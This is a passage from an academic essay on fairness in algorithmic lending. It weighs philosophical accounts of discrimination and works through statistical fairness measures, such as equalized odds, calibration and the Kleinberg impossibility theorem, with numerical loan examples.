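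Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, makes a different distinction, between using a past injustice to predict behavior and using a trait that the injustice caused. He imagines two prisons deciding whom to release early. One counts having been abused as a child against prisoners because it predicts reoffending. The other uses a personality test for violent tendencies, which some prisoners fail because they were abused as children. Eidelson can see why the first policy makes people uneasy, but he finds no similar objection to the second. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the prison is not making use of anyone's abuse.

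Income resembles the personality test because it would help predict repayment even in a perfectly just society, whereas race probably would not. A lender that prices loans by race therefore profits from a correlation that injustice created, while a lender that prices them by income does not necessarily do so. Eidelson directs this argument against Hellman's account of disparate impact, and he grants in a footnote that her account of direct sex discrimination could survive it. The argument is useful for lending beyond its criticism of Hellman, because it supplies the distinction between race and income that her principle lacked.

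Eidelson doubts that the compounding is what makes such cases wrong. Suppose a wealthy woman who recently emigrated from Africa, and who has suffered little racial injustice, loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. The decision doesn't deepen any past wrong to her, but it seems objectionable in the same way. He suggests that the decision-maker expresses a kind of comfort with the unjust pattern by using it. An aware credit model would do the same to her by raising the price of her loan because of other people's circumstances. Hellman has replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

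Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* that people are instead responding mostly to a duty, whatever the lender's reasons, not to further harm those who are already unjustly worse off. That duty would protect Darnell without anyone having to trace how his credit history came about, but it would protect the wealthy immigrant much less.

### Patterns, status and harm

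Eidelson's own theory concerns the harm that inequality goes on to cause. He calls it "patterned inequality" when the worse-off members of a society disproportionately belong to one socially recognised group. This pattern does damage that the same amount of inequality would not do if it were scattered at random. People use visible group membership to guess at hidden traits. Members of the group expect this and invest less in qualifications that others will discount, which makes the guess more accurate. Where friends and neighbours mostly belong to the same group, each person's bad luck also reduces the help available to the others. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) contrasts this view with Hellman's theory, which depends on the starting point being illegitimate, whereas for Eidelson a severe pattern is enough.

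Lower prices for women and higher prices for Black borrowers have opposite effects on the pattern, so the theory favours the first correction and counts against the second. But Eidelson adds that if a bank relaxes its mortgage criteria and many of the new borrowers lose their homes, they could end up worse off than if the bank had refused them, and the pattern could get worse too. In that case his theory would support the stricter criteria.

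The qualification applies differently to the two effects of the racial correction, refused loans and higher prices. Refusing someone who would probably have defaulted may spare her a ruined credit record. Charging more for a loan the lender still makes doesn't protect the borrower in this way, and the larger payments may make default more likely. So the patterned inequality theory could allow a lender to use race to refuse harmful loans but not to raise the price of other loans. The audit can't show how many of the refusals would have protected the applicant.

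Moreau's argument in *Faces of Inequality* starts from social status. A subordinated group has less power than others across many parts of life. It also has less authority, so its members are less likely to be believed when they complain. Other people defer to them less and censure them more, and stereotypes make all this look justified. For Moreau, acting on a stereotype can be wrong even if it is statistically true, because doing so can keep the group subordinate. A surcharge on Black borrowers could therefore be wrong even if it accurately reflected risk.

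Moreau's account also points to a possible problem with the blind model. She uses the term "structural accommodations" for arrangements that quietly suit one group and make everyone else look like an exception, such as the academic tenure clock, which runs out during the years when many women would have children. A credit model trained mainly on male borrowers could similarly treat the typical man's record as normal and misprice loans to women whose records mean something different. On this view, the gender correction would remove an unfair arrangement, and refusing to make the correction would need a justification.

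In *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, a chapter of the same book, Moreau adds two wrongs to subordination. One is the loss of deliberative freedom, roughly the freedom to plan one's life without having to treat a trait such as race as a disadvantage. The other is being left without a basic good, meaning something a person needs to be, and be seen as, the equal of others. A mortgage might be a basic good where owning a home marks full membership of the community, and so might a car loan where people can't get to work without a car.

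The freedom strand of Moreau's theory counts more against the gender correction, because a man who pays $55 more for being a man has to treat his gender as a cost, though a small one. *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* argues that deliberative freedom gives no distinct ground for objecting to discrimination. It also argues that Moreau never fully explains when or why subordination is wrong. The first criticism would remove her main reason to worry about the man. The second is more serious, because any lender that refuses risky applicants will refuse more people from poorer groups, and Moreau has to explain which refusals are unjust.

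In *Born Free and Equal?*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong mainly because of the harm it does. Few people think every dollar of harm counts equally. If losses matter more when they fall on people who are undeservedly badly off, the surcharge on Black borrowers looks bad and the discount for women looks acceptable, at least while women are poorer than men. If every dollar did count equally, moving $55 from a man to a woman would do as much harm as good, and the aware model might be better overall because its prices fit risk more closely.

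This approach is weak because it gives race and gender no special status. Eidelson observes that concern for the worst off applies equally to a rule based on education or any other accident of birth. A harm-based critic can reply that race and gender deserve special attention because employers, landlords and lenders all treat the same groups in the same way, so the harm accumulates. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on evidence of cumulative harm that no single lender is likely to have.

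### Whether the reasons are symmetrical

In both corrections the lender uses the trait to make a better forecast. A bank that refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods for decades might instead use race to make up for it. If its normal cut-off is an estimated risk of 9.1%, as for the crude bank described earlier, it might approve Black applicants at up to 11%. At that limit it would expect to lose $210 on each $10,000 loan. Of every 100 people it accepted at 11%, 89 would repay a loan they could not otherwise have had, and 11 would default. American lenders have run schemes to widen access, called special purpose credit programs.

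| Reason against using the trait | Lower price for women | Higher price for Black borrowers | Wider access for a long-excluded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every generalisation wrongs individuals | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Disrespect for autonomy | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Nobody chooses the trait | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if strict |
| It demeans | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| It compounds injustice | Allows | Counts against | Allows |
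| It worsens patterned inequality | Favours | Counts against, unless it prevents harmful loans | Favours, unless defaults do more damage |
| It subordinates | Allows | Forbids | Allows |
| It limits deliberative freedom | Counts slightly against | Counts against | Counts slightly against |
| It harms the badly off | Probably allows | Probably forbids for prices, unclear for refusals | Depends on the defaults |

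Mougan and Brand are strict about the use of unchosen traits, but they think Kant's principle may permit a preference for underprivileged groups, because the principle rules out indifference to people in vulnerable circumstances.

Moreau describes a symmetrical view, which some scholars find in American constitutional law, that discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by irrelevant traits. On this view, a university that rejects a white student for his race wrongs him in the same way as one that rejects a Black student for hers, even if he loses no status and the policy helps a disadvantaged minority. The view is easy to apply and protects everybody on the same terms. It is awkward for credit, though, because the audit shows that race and gender are relevant to the forecast. Its defenders must therefore mean that these traits are morally irrelevant, and they still have to explain why.

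Most of the other theories are asymmetrical because they are about inequality between groups, so they allow lenders to use a trait to help the group that is behind. A lender that corrects the error about women but leaves the error about Black borrowers in place should admit that it is no longer simply following the evidence and has to justify its choice on grounds of equality.

Any discount for one group also burdens somebody else. Suppose the lender in the example charges women the 6.4% that just covers their risk and leaves men at 8.7%. It then loses about $217 on the average loan to a man, and must raise other prices or earn less. Those who favour the asymmetry therefore have to argue that a burden on men is easier to justify than one on Black borrowers. The theories about demeaning, compounding and subordination all supply such an argument, but it applies to men in general and will be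 less convincing to a poor man whose extra $55 helps to pay for a rich woman's discount.

The asymmetry is also harder to apply to people who belong to more than one group. Under an asymmetrical rule, a Black woman would get the discount for her gender but not the surcharge for her race, so her price would be lower than the best estimate of her risk would justify. Someone who accepts the theory of subordination or of patterned inequality can defend that result, but someone who supported the gender correction only because it was accurate can't.

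### A constraint or a cost

It remains open whether an objection to using race or gender is a constraint, which rules out the use however much good it would do, or a consideration that a larger benefit can outweigh. Philosophers associate constraints with Kant, and Mougan and Brand defend them for credit models. They criticise the usual practice of balancing fairness against predictive performance, partly because judgments based on consequences change with circumstances, while duties do not. Hellman explicitly presents her principle against compounding injustice as a consideration that can be outweighed. However, she supports prohibiting most explicit uses of race and sex, because they tend both to demean people and to compound injustice.

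An engineer would build different systems for these two clients. For someone who holds that gender must never count, the engineer deletes it and then makes the model as accurate as possible with what remains. For someone who treats the use of gender as a cost, the engineer keeps it and adds a penalty. Let w be the share of the gender correction that the lender applies, from 0 for the blind model to 1 for the aware one. In the example with equal groups, the model's error for each group is 2(1 − w) percentage points. One simple way to combine squared error with a moral penalty is

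4(1 − w)² + λw²

where λ is the weight on avoiding the use of gender. The total is smallest when w = 4 / (4 + λ). With λ at 4, the lender applies half the correction and estimates women's risk at 7% and men's at 9%. With λ at 36 it applies a tenth, giving 7.8% and 8.2%. No finite weight brings the correction to zero under this formula. Someone who thinks that even a slight use of gender is wrong won't be satisfied by a larger λ.

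The weighted approach also depends on how the engineer measures the benefit of accuracy. Even a mild moral objection could outweigh the tiny gain in AUC that the audit found, but the same objection might not outweigh the benefit if it is measured by the number of women who get a loan or a fairer price. By choosing a measure, which can look like a technical decision, the engineer may settle the moral question before anyone has discussed it.

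A fairness constraint can apply to a system's inputs or to its results. The familiar constraint is blindness, which means the system never receives data on race. Mougan and Brand instead favour predictions that are statistically independent of race, which is a condition on the results. Where groups differ in risk, an engineer will usually need data on race to meet that condition. Two people who both refuse to trade fairness for accuracy could therefore disagree about whether to build the system with data on race.

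A lender could also adopt a one-sided constraint, under which a protected characteristic may lower a disadvantaged group's price but never raise it. The engineer would run both a blind model and an aware model and charge members of that group the lower of the two prices. The constraint matches the conclusions of the demeaning and subordination accounts quite closely. Someone would also have to draw up and defend a list of disadvantaged groups.

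Estimating risk can be separated from acting on the estimate. Eidelson cites work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the group it selects should keep the most accurate predictor and change the cut-off instead. A lender could handle the racial error in a similar way, by using an aware model to estimate its likely losses, setting aside enough money to cover them, and still charging Black borrowers the price from the blind model. Nobody would pay more for being Black, and the lender would know how much the lower price cost it. This arrangement could satisfy someone who objects to the surcharge, but not someone who objects to any use of race.

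## Statistical measures of fairness and why they conflict

Mougan and Brand demand that predictions be independent of race, which is one way to make an outcome rule precise enough to test. Researchers have proposed many others, and the same set of loans can meet one and badly fail another.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It gives each applicant a high or low score. As in ordinary credit scoring, a high score means the applicant is safe. In both groups, 90% of high scorers and 70% of low scorers would repay. Group A has 800 high scorers and group B has 400. The lender approves every high scorer and nobody else.

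| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, would repay | 720 | 360 |
| High score, would default | 80 | 40 |
| Low score, would repay | 140 | 420 |
| Low score, would default | 60 | 180 |
| Base rate (share who would repay) | 86% | 78% |

No real lender could fill in the two rows for low scorers, whom it refuses, but the example pretends that somebody knows.

### What the measures compare

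Demographic parity means equal approval rates:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

The vertical bar means "among". Here the rates are 80% and 40%, so the lender fails. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) formally defined this measure as "statistical parity", though versions of the idea are older. It also argued that parity isn't enough, because a lender hostile to group B could meet the target by approving B's least qualified applicants, then point to their defaults as a reason to stop lending to the group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) adds that demographic parity would rule out even decisions based on a perfect forecast. Here, a lender that knew who would repay would approve 86% of A and 78% of B.

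Hardt and his co-authors proposed two measures that a perfect forecast would satisfy. Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay:

P(approved | A, would repay) = P(approved | B, would repay)

In group A the lender approves 720 of the 860 people who would repay, or 83.7%. In group B it approves 360 of 780, or 46.2%. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default:

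P(approved | A, would default) = P(approved | B, would default)

The lender approves 80 of A's 140 future defaulters (57.1%) and 40 of B's 220 (18.2%), so it fails this measure as well. Both measures require knowing who would repay. Bargh (2026) points out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that reliable information about this isn't always available, whereas anyone with a list of decisions can check demographic parity.

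Calibration within groups concerns the score and not the decision. For every score s,

P(would repay | score s, A) = P(would repay | score s, B)

The example satisfies calibration by construction, since a high score means a 90% chance of repayment in either group. Without calibration, a lender would have a reason to consider an applicant's group as well as the score. Calibration is the oldest of these measures. Researchers in educational testing used it as a fairness criterion in the 1960s, according to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018). The same paper finds that ordinary training for accuracy often produces calibration as a by-product. It did not do so for the blind model that Coots and colleagues built, where women defaulted less often than men with the same score.

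A related measure, predictive parity, applies to the decision. It requires that approved borrowers repay equally often in each group:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B)

In this example, 90% of approved borrowers in both groups repay. The lender's score is equally reliable for both groups and the lender applies the same cut-off to everyone, but a creditworthy member of B is still little more than half as likely to get a loan as a creditworthy member of A.

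### Chouldechova's identity

A public dispute over COMPAS, a tool some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, drew attention to this conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The tool's developer answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that the label's equal reliability largely explained the disparity ProPublica had found.

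Her argument needs only some counting. For a group of N applicants, let p now stand for the base rate, and let V be the share of approved applicants who repay. Let T be the approval rate among people who would repay and F the approval rate among people who would default. The lender then approves N × p × T people who will repay and N × (1 − p) × F who will default. Among approved borrowers, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is also (1 − V) / V, so

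(1 − p) × F / (p × T) = (1 − V) / V

and therefore

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × T

Both groups in the example fit:

- Group A: 0.86/0.14 × 0.10/0.90 × 0.837 = 0.571
- Group B: 0.78/0.22 × 0.10/0.90 × 0.462 = 0.182

The lender's decisions have the same V in both groups, but the base rates differ, so F is 68% of T in group A and 39% of T in group B. Suppose better data allowed the lender to approve 80% of the people who would repay in each group, with 90% of its borrowers in each group still repaying. It would then have to approve about 55% of the people who would default in group A and 32% in group B. As long as some borrowers default and the base rates differ, a lender with predictive parity can't have equalized odds unless it approves nobody.

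In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and the risk label was equally reliable for both groups, its error rates had to differ between them in some way.

### Equalizing one measure at a time

The lender could change its decisions to meet whichever measure it cares about. In the table below, the lender knows each applicant's group and picks at random when it approves only some of the people with a given score. Each cell gives the percentage for A and then for B.

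| Who gets a loan | All applicants approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approved borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All high scorers | 80 / 40 | 84 / 46 | 57 / 18 | 90 / 90 |
| 400 high scorers from each group | 40 / 40 | 42 / 46 | 29 / 18 | 90 / 90 |
| All high scorers, and 418 low scorers from B | 80 / 82 | 84 / 84 | 57 / 75 | 90 / 80 |
| 593 high scorers from A; 400 high and 177 low from B | 59 / 58 | 62 / 62 | 42 / 42 | 90 / 84 |
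| 560 high scorers from A; 400 high and 130 low from B | 56 / 53 | 59 / 58 | 40 / 36 | 90 / 85 |

Approving 400 high scorers from each group satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this is possible even when base rates differ, but that it can force the lender to turn away most of the creditworthy people in one group. Here the lender refuses half of A's high scorers without approving any more people in B.

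Adding 418 low scorers from B to the approvals achieves equal opportunity but reverses the gap among defaulters, because the lender then approves people from B whom it would refuse if they were in A. To achieve equalized odds, the lender must refuse 207 of A's high scorers and approve 177 of B's low scorers. Hardt and his co-authors use this method, with different cut-offs for different groups and a lottery where necessary, because it adjusts the output of an existing model without retraining it.

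Every row after the first breaks the input rule. The percentages don't show how the changes affect the lender's profits or the borrowers who later default.

### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's identity applies at a particular cut-off, so one might hope to avoid the conflict by designing a better score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this can't work in general. They considered three conditions:

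- Calibration within groups, in the strict sense that a score of 90% means 90% of the people who receive it repay, in each group.
- Repayers have the same average score in both groups.
- Defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

The conditions on averages, which the paper calls "balance", are a version of equalized odds for scores. The paper proves that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

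The example is enough to see why. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay: 800 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.7 = 860 for A, and 780 for B. Now suppose that defaulters average x in both groups and repayers average y in both. Adding up the scores again gives

140x + 860y = 860

220x + 780y = 780

The first equation simplifies to x ≈ 6.1(1 − y) and the second to x ≈ 3.5(1 − y). Both can hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, so every defaulter scores 0% and every repayer 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and the lender could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that wouldn't help it choose among applicants. The lender's actual scores average 86.7% for repayers in A and 79.2% for repayers in B, and 81.4% for defaulters in A and 73.6% for defaulters in B.

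The proof applies however the lender produced the scores. A loan officer who estimated risks by hand would face the same limit, so going back to human judgement would not avoid it.

Dropping one of the conditions does not fully resolve the conflict. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) kept calibration and required only one kind of error to match between groups. They found that the best method is to take the group with the better predictions and replace the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's average. They called this solution unsatisfactory, and in the example it cannot make the groups match. Repayers in A have an average score of 86.7%, and giving every applicant in A the group's average would lower that only to 86%, still well above the 79.2% for repayers in B.

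*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof of a broader conflict between three requirements: scores have the same distribution in both groups, they have the same distribution in both groups among repayers and among defaulters, and they are calibrated. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet any two of them. The lender that approves 400 high scorers from each group is not a counterexample, because predictive parity covers only the people it approves. Calibration would also require equal repayment rates among those it refuses, but 83% of them would have repaid in group A and 70% in group B.

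They also prove that no finite list of such tests can certify a model as fair, even when base rates are equal. Each test compares one average between the groups, and if the groups' data differ at all, some average outside the list will differ too. The result is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it, because many of those differences would not seem unfair to anyone.

### How much room the theorem leaves

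The theorem concerns exact equality, which few lenders would insist on. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved an approximate version, in which a score that nearly meets all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But the proof doesn't establish how close is close enough in practice. In the example, the base rates differ by 8 points, and in the last row of the table the two groups are within 5 points of each other on all four measures of the lender's decisions.

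In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates and predictive values that would keep two groups within a chosen tolerance. With no tolerance, combinations existed only where base rates were equal. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many for base rates up to about 20 points apart. They then examined real data, including records of 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted. However many customers they had to select, they could find a set that kept both error rates and predictive parity within tolerance.

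These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a lender could do the same. Bell and colleagues chose their sets knowing who had defaulted, which shows that a fair selection existed, but a lender would have to find it from application forms. A fixed tolerance also allows larger relative gaps between groups when a lender approves few people. If the lender in the example had money for only 280 loans and gave them to 150 high scorers from A and 130 from B, it would be within 5 points on every measure, yet a future defaulter from A would be nearly twice as likely to get a loan as one from B. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) describes a more practical tool, which adjusts a model's existing output to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time.

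Another way round the theorem is to apply calibration to the scores and equalized odds to the decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when this is possible, and the equalized-odds row of the table provides an example. Suppose the lender replaces its original scores. In A, it gives 90% to the 593 people it approves and 80% to the other 407. In B, it gives 84% to the 577 it approves and 70% to the rest. Each new score is the true repayment rate of the people who receive it, so the scores are calibrated, and a single cut-off of 82% produces equalized odds. However, the new scores are less informative than the old ones. The 207 high scorers from A whom the lender refuses now have the same score as A's low scorers, although they are more likely to repay.

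Reich and Vijaykumar used American survey data to simulate a lender. With the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Their adjusted scores were still calibrated and brought both figures to 72.7%. Approved borrowers in the two groups still repay at different rates, so they don't claim to have removed every conflict.

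Better prediction reduces the problem without any such blurring. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for any score that is calibrated across all applicants taken together,

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of repayers − A's share of defaulters)

Imbalance here is a weighted sum of the gaps in average scores among repayers and among defaulters, and miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences in repayment between people with the same score. In the example the mean squared error is 0.138, and A makes up 52.4% of repayers and 38.9% of defaulters, so the total is about 0.019. All of it is imbalance, since the scores are calibrated within groups. If the lender halved its mean squared error, the total would halve as well. If it adjusted the scores without improving them, it could only exchange one kind of unfairness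 for another, and an adjustment that made them less accurate would increase the total. Elzayn and Goldin saw this pattern when they tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data. (Gaps in opposite directions cancel in these sums, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each gap is small.)

The theorem also takes the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider people who change their behaviour in response to what is at stake. A lender might, for instance, offer members of group B a larger discount on their next loan for repaying this one, until both groups repaid equally often. Equalized odds and predictive parity could then both hold. But the same decision would carry different rewards for each group, which many people would also consider unfair. The approach also assumes that borrowers can choose to repay, but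 someone who has lost her job often can't.

If a lender has to give up one of the measures, the mathematics does not help it choose which. Kleinberg and his co-authors state that they make no recommendation. The choice depends on which differences between groups are morally objectionable.

### Treating similar people similarly

All of these measures compare groups, and a lender can satisfy them while treating two very similar people differently. Under the equalized-odds policy, a high scorer from B is certain to get a loan, while one from A has a 74% chance. Dwork and her co-authors proposed a standard for individuals that would forbid this. They require that for every pair of applicants x and y,

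D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Individual fairness requires that D(M(x), M(y)) be no greater than d(x, y) for any two applicants x and y. M(x) is the set of chances that the lender gives applicant x, such as an 80% chance of approval and a 20% chance of refusal. D measures how far apart two sets of chances are, which for a yes-or-no decision can be the difference in the chance of approval. The distance d runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different the two applicants are for the purposes of the loan.

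The rule's effect depends almost entirely on d, the distance assigned to each pair of applicants. If two people with the same score are at distance 0, the lender must give them the same chance of approval, whatever their group. If a high scorer and a low scorer are at distance 1, the lender may approve one and refuse the other. If the distance between them is instead 0.2, to match the difference in their chances of repaying, the lender can approve the high scorer for certain only if it gives the low scorer at least an 80% chance of approval.

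The distance also limits the gap between the groups' approval rates. Group A would have the same mix of scores as group B if 40% of A's members had low scores instead of high ones, so the gap in approval rates can be at most 40% of the distance between a high score and a low one. That is 40 percentage points if the distance is 1 and 8 if it is 0.2. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Individual fairness therefore produces demographic parity when the groups are similar, but can allow a very large gap when they aren't.

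Dwork and colleagues use loan advertisements to show how a lender could treat similar people similarly and still discriminate against a minority. In their example, nearly all members of the minority have low credit scores, and the lender shows better terms to people with high scores. A hostile lender could then replace the advertisement for low scorers with an offensive one, which would drive away most of the minority and relatively few other customers. Requiring demographic parity as well would prevent this, but the lender would have to show nearly everyone the same mix of advertisements. Dwork and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps the rule of similar treatment for pairs of people within each group and relaxes it for pairs from different groups.

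Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the distances that measure how similar two applicants are, and the public to debate them. Hardt and colleagues object that a suitable measure of distance can be hard to find. The method in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) needs only a small random sample of distances, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers similar subgroups and not every similar pair.

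Even with a small sample, somebody has to judge whether two particular people are alike. In Gillis's college example, a White applicant and a minority applicant, neither of whom has a degree, look alike on paper but differ in risk. Dwork and colleagues mention the option of adjusting the distances between people so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, on the grounds that unequal access to resources has left some of the disadvantaged group's potential undeveloped. A regulator who thought a loan should depend only on the applicant's present ability to repay would set the distances differently.

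## Which measure of fairness matters morally

In the example from the previous section, the lender refuses 420 of the 780 people in group B who would repay, and 140 of the 860 in group A. Suppose Ruth is one of the 420. People with her low score have a 70% chance of repaying, and the lender approves only people at 90%. She would have repaid, so the lender has made a mistake about her. Philosophers disagree about whether she can also complain that the lender makes this mistake with 54% of the repayers in group B but only 16% of those in group A.

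### What to believe and what to do

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. If a score is equally reliable for both groups, people who see it know what to believe about the person scored, whereas error rates help them decide what to do. In one example, a mother finds a live bat in the house. The doctor thinks her baby is very unlikely to have rabies but recommends the shots anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a mistaken conviction is much worse than a mistaken award of damages.

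A lender's cut-off also reflects a view about whether it is worse to refuse someone who would repay or to approve someone who would default. Hellman thinks fairness requires weighing these two mistakes the same way for each group, so she compares the ratio between their rates. In group A, the lender refuses 16% of repayers and approves 57% of defaulters, a ratio of about 0.3. In group B the figures are 54% and 18%, a ratio of about 3. The lender seems more concerned with avoiding wrongful refusals in group A and wrongful approvals in group B.

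Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead. Here the lender used one cut-off for everyone, and the ratios differ because more of B's applicants fall below it. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a warning that something may be wrong. They give the lender an extra reason to pay for better data and to ask whether past injustice explains the difference in risk.

Hellman's example of doubtful data is an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state defended the law with figures on drunk-driving arrests. Justice Brennan was unconvinced, since police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home. Default records could mislead similarly if a lender's staff offered some late payers a new repayment schedule and sent others straight to debt collectors. In Hellman's view, Ruth's group is owed an investigation, and whether the lender has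 treated Ruth unfairly depends partly on the result.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. He lists eleven statistical measures, including demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration within groups, and asks which a fair predictor must satisfy. To answer this, he describes an obviously fair predictor and checks which measures it fails.

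In one thought experiment, everyone in a population randomly receives a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. They then enter one of two rooms, also at random. A predictor reads each person's label, uses it as their score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The predictor ignores the rooms and uses the one fact that matters, and no other method could be expected to do as well. It is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

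Now suppose the first room has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while the second has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads at exactly their labeled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. In lending terms, heads stands for repaying the loan, and a prediction of heads stands for getting it.

| | First room | Second room | Measure that requires equality |
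|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: predicted heads | 60% | 50% | Demographic parity |
| People who get heads: predicted heads | 90% | 60% | Equal opportunity |
| People who get tails: predicted heads | 30% | 40% | Equalized odds, with the row above |
| People predicted heads: get heads | 75% | 60% | Predictive parity |
| Everyone: wrong prediction | 20% | 40% | Equal overall error |

The predictor fails all of these measures and five others on Hedden's list. The rooms have the same base rate, so the impossibility theorem does not explain the failures. The predictor satisfies only calibration, because people with the same label have the same chance of heads in either room. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten measures is necessary for fairness. He also finds calibration appealing in its own right, since without it the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group.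 Ruth's score is calibrated, so on his view the scoring system has not been unfair to her as a member of B.

One counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't always necessary, so Hedden's critics have to say why lending is different. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises an argument she made with Eleonora Viganò and others that a coin's label describes that person's own coin, whereas a lender scores an applicant using the records of other people who resemble her. The difference is real, but Hedden's second version of the case largely avoids it. He suggests taking any calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults and randomly assigning the people it scores to two rooms. The same measures can fail, yet nobody would say that the algorithm had wronged people because of their room.

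A more important difference is that the rooms have no history. Hedden admits that race and gender, unlike his rooms, influence what ends up in a person's file, but he thinks this doesn't affect what fairness as such requires of a predictor. Critics who think fairness always depends on how real groups have treated each other won't accept the rooms as a test case, and more examples with coins are unlikely to persuade them.

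### Clear cases and close calls

The first room has mostly clear cases and the second has only close calls, so the same method makes more mistakes in the second. This is the problem of inframarginality, which also made default rates a poor test of a lender's pricing. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) brought it into the debate about algorithms, because a group's error rates also depend on people far from the cut-off.

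Suppose 1,000 more people from group B apply, each with a 99% chance of repaying, and the lender approves them all. The share of B's repayers who get a loan rises from 46% to 76%. Nothing changes for Ruth or anyone else who had already applied. A lender worried about its figures could get the same improvement by advertising to rich people in B.

In *Fairness in Machine Learning* (a 2020 paper, separate from the 2017 one with the same main title), Robert Long imagines a professor grading two discussion sections. Every paper deserves an A or a B, and in both sections one in five of the Bs is a mistake. In Section 1, 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A get a B, compared with 4 of 10 in Section 2. Filbert, one of the 4, protests that deserving students in his section were four times as likely to lose their A. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the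 professor would have read his paper the same way there. He argues that a difference in error rates gives nobody a complaint of unfairness between groups if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, though Filbert can still complain about the mistake in his own grade.

If Ruth had sent in the same application as a member of A, the lender would have given her the same score and refused her. In both groups, 70% of the people it refuses would have repaid. So Long's argument seems to apply to her, but only because it holds her application fixed. Holding the application fixed is natural for discussion sections but much less so for race. If Ruth had grown up in A, she might have had a better salary, or parents who could cover a missed payment, and 80% of A's applicants have high scores. So she has a reason to prefer A. Long could reply that her real grievance is about salaries and family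 wealth, and that the error rate is only a symptom. That seems right, but it changes what her complaint is about without answering it.

Long suspects that equal opportunity appeals to us because it would be right in a different situation, where the lender knows who will repay. If a lender knew that 150 applicants would all repay but had money for only 120 of them, it should hold a lottery that gave each an 80% chance, whatever their group. Real lenders don't know who will repay, so they can equalise repayers' chances across groups only by treating people who pose the same risk differently.

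Equal error rates can also be a poor guide when a low score brings help. Long imagines officials giving cash to defendants likely to be rearrested. A bank might likewise offer free debt advice to its low scorers. It would then offer unneeded advice to 54% of B's repayers and 16% of A's. To equalise those rates, it would have to withdraw advice from people in B or extend it to more people in A, regardless of who needs it.

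Long doesn't insist on one cut-off for everybody. He thinks a fair cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the people affected, and that can differ between groups. The crude bank from earlier sections shows what this could mean for Ruth. Let i again be the total interest as a share of the loan, and let h be the harm that a refusal does to someone who would have repaid, measured in the same way. A bank that counted this harm would lend when

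(1 − p) · (i + h) > p

where p is the probability of default. With total interest of 15%, Ruth's risk of 30% qualifies only if h is at least 28%, or about $2,800 on a $10,000 loan. That could be true of someone who needs a car to keep her job. If it is true more often in B, because B's members have fewer other places to borrow, Long's approach supports a looser cut-off for B. (Harm to borrowers who default would count the other way.) The two groups could have identical base rates and the argument would be just as good.

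### The case for equal error rates

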